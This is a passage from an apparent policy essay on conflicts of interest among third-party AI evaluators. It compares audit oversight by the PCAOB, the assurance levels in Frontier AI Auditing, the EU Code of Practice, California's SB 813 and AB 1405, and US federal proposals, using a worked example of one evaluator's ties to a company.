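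The two teams may also differ in skill, so if the second gets more out of the model, that doesn't prove the first was lenient. An oversight body could avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model and counting how often evaluators find it. This would only work if evaluators couldn't tell these exercises from real work, which will be hard to ensure when so few companies build such models.

Reviews like METR's assessments of Anthropic's risk reports are the hardest to repeat. A second reviewer with the same confidential evidence could judge whether the conclusion was reasonable, but reasonable people will often disagree.

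Repeat testing also depends on good records. Government AI institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU, have published guidance for third-party evaluators that would help. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends recording every change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Its sections run from choosing a test's objectives to fixing faulty code, and none deals with conflicts of interest.

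### Licences, inspections and penalties

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to watch over the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB registers audit firms and sets their standards. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

US companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors must now make the choice instead of the managers. Congress did not adopt anything like Gujarat's random assignment or central payment, so US audit regulation tests how much inspection can achieve when the client still pays the auditor.

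Outside inspection seems to make some difference in financial auditing. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect them with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

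But PCAOB staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors tend to pick risky ones.

Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired PCAOB staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and then altered some of its past work. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. An AI oversight body would need rules on staff moving between it and the evaluators it inspects, and it would have to keep secret which evaluations it planned to check.

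The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a lenient report saves an evaluator $360,000. If the oversight body inspects 10% of evaluations and recognises half of the lenient ones it sees, the evaluator has a 5% chance of being caught. Leniency would then lose money on average only if the fine exceeded $7.2 million, which is close to SecureBio's 2024 revenue of $7.3 million. If the body inspected half of all evaluations and recognised 80% of the lenient ones it saw, a fine of just over $900,000 would be enough.

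Small evaluators could not pay the larger fine, so the threat would have to be the loss of a licence. That threat may not be credible in a field with three qualified biology testers, because closing one of them would hurt the public too.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit AI counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would oversee only the auditors, whereas the pollution regulator in Gujarat could also punish the factories being audited. Honest reports led those factories to pollute less because the regulator had that power. At present, an AI company that gets a bad evaluation usually faces nothing worse than embarrassment.

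### Independence rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, has nearly 50 authors, including staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI. As with AEF-1, evaluators helped write their own rules, though not every author endorses every proposal.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit deserves. The independence rules become stricter at each level:

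- **AAL-1** is an audit of one AI system lasting a few weeks or months. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says and makes standard conflict disclosures. This was the best existing practice in January 2026.
- **AAL-2** takes months at least and draws mainly on evidence that the auditor has gathered directly. It adds cooling-off periods, limits on reliance on one client and published terms of engagement.
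- **AAL-3** is a continuous audit over several years. The company may not pay for it, and an oversight body can see the unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself.
- **AAL-4** should detect deliberate deception by the company. It involves several separately chosen teams with "no shared dependencies".

AAL-4 is the only level that clearly addresses Bak-Coleman's worry about a small community with the same funders, because a large donor common to two evaluators would presumably count as a shared dependency. It is also the furthest off, and Brundage and colleagues thought it might become possible in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

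They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Companies would therefore still pay for the audits that most readers will see in the next few years. This is a realistic compromise, but clients paying their auditors is the problem that the Gujarat experiment was designed to fix.

Limiting how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client is hard in AI because few companies build frontier models. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An evaluator with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit. An evaluator could also find other customers, but it would then spend less time on the models that matter most.

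The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the audited company, but other team members would only have to disclose theirs. This is weaker than Apollo Research's recusal rule. Under the proposal, a tester with $10 million of a company's shares could score its model as long as someone else led the audit.

### The EU's definition of independence

The legal definitions are easier to compare with an example. Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $8 million a year is about to test a model built by Company X. It has the following ties:

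- Company X gives it free tokens worth $500,000 a year at public prices. It uses some for testing and some to write its own software.
- One of its testers left Company X five months ago, after working on the safeguards that the evaluator is about to test.
- A foundation that provides 20% of its income owns $300 million of Company X's shares.

The fullest definition in force is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following the code comply with the Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026.

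Companies that sign must have independent outside evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. A company may skip this step if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

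An independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control" in reaching its conclusions. Contracts and "suitable conflict of interest policies" help ensure this.

The ban on operational dependence presumably covers only arrangements such as relying on the company's staff to run the tests. A literal ban would exclude every evaluator, because none can test an unreleased model without the company's cooperation.

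The evaluator in the example would probably pass. Under the code, companies are supposed to give evaluators enough computing power, so tokens for testing can hardly count against it. Tokens for its own software could count against it if it would struggle without them, but $500,000 is only about 6% of its budget. The code has no specific rule on former employees, so the tester's position depends on the evaluator's own conflict policy. The foundation is not Company X, and a small shareholder is unlikely to count as an associate.

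Company X also appoints the evaluator, so it is the first to judge whether the evaluator is independent. If a stricter definition of independence left only two qualified evaluators and both were busy, Company X could use the exception and release the model without an outside test.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" and has until 2028 to write the criteria.

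The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) closely resembles the EU's definition but omits the word "financial". An organisation should have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, but the law expressly allows the company to pay it at "reasonable market rates" if the payment doesn't depend on the results. The agency must still consider whether the organisation ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgement.

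Since such an effect is rarely visible, the agency would have to decide from the circumstances whether the tokens, the tester or the foundation's shares were acceptable. It would at least have relevant information, because applicants must submit documents that let the agency check their claims, and designated organisations must report each year any funding changes that bear on their independence. The agency's procedures for suspending an organisation must take account of conflicts of interest and false statements.

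SB 813 does not require any company to be audited. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version under which courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. That would have given companies a strong reason to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission and minimum safety standards in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes but still considered the scheme premature.

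AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, 2026) is more specific about conflicts. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports may fall outside this definition because they judge how large a risk is. But California already requires large developers to follow a published safety framework, so an embedded evaluator that checked whether Anthropic was following its framework might well have to register.

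An auditor may not do a covered audit if it has any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself. The law also has some firmer rules:

- Auditors may not review their own work.
- People working on an audit may not seek or discuss a job with the company during it.
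- Anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months may not work on the audit.

The tester in the example would have to stay off the project for another seven months. The rule would not apply if the tester had worked in Company X's sales department. The tokens and the foundation are harder to judge. AB 1405's wording does not limit the forbidden relationships to those with the audited company, so a large donor with $300 million at stake could arguably disqualify the evaluator. This makes AB 1405's definition the broadest. It resembles METR's own question about what a reasonable outsider would think, except that a state agency can overrule the auditor's answer.

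An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version dropped that rule, so an auditor can start discussing a job with the company within days of finishing.

Enforcement is fairly weak. The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, but the law does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. The main penalty is removal from the register, after a chance to fix the problem. Auditors do have to keep their evidence for ten years, which would make rechecking possible, and they are barred from punishing employees who report violations. They owe their report only to the company, so the public may never see it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

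Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two bills, which let companies choose and pay their evaluators. Such laws are easier to endorse, though both companies have also said they want outside assessment to grow.

### The White House accord

In late September President Trump presented a one-page voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", CNBC reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding". CNBC's account includes no test of independence, so each company can decide for itself what "independent" means.

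The table shows how the evaluator in the example would probably fare under each set of rules.

| Rules | Free tokens | Tester who left five months ago | Foundation with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Allowed, unless the evaluator depends on them | Left to the evaluator's own policy | Allowed |
| California SB 813 | Agency decides | Agency decides | Agency decides |
| California AB 1405 | Unclear | Barred from this audit | Could disqualify the evaluator |
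| AAL-1 | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose, if it counts as a conflict |
| AAL-2 | Probably allowed at 6% of budget | Barred, or limited to a narrow technical task | No clear rule |
| White House accord | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides |

The rules on former employees are the clearest, probably because lawmakers could copy them from financial auditing. The rules on donors who own shares are the least settled, since most audit firms earn their income from fees and have no donors.

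### The federal bills

Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, relies on independent verification organisations like California's. Fathom, the policy nonprofit that proposed this approach in 2025, helped draft the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing evaluators wouldn't by itself prevent that if the companies still chose and paid them.

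Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two other proposals from later in the year. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Like the FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Evaluations could then have consequences for the companies, as audits did for Gujarat's factories.

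Government evaluators would not need donors, and a law could guarantee their access, but they would have other conflicts. AI companies could hire them away at several times their salary, and their superiors might not welcome bad news about an industry that drives the economy. In September Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".
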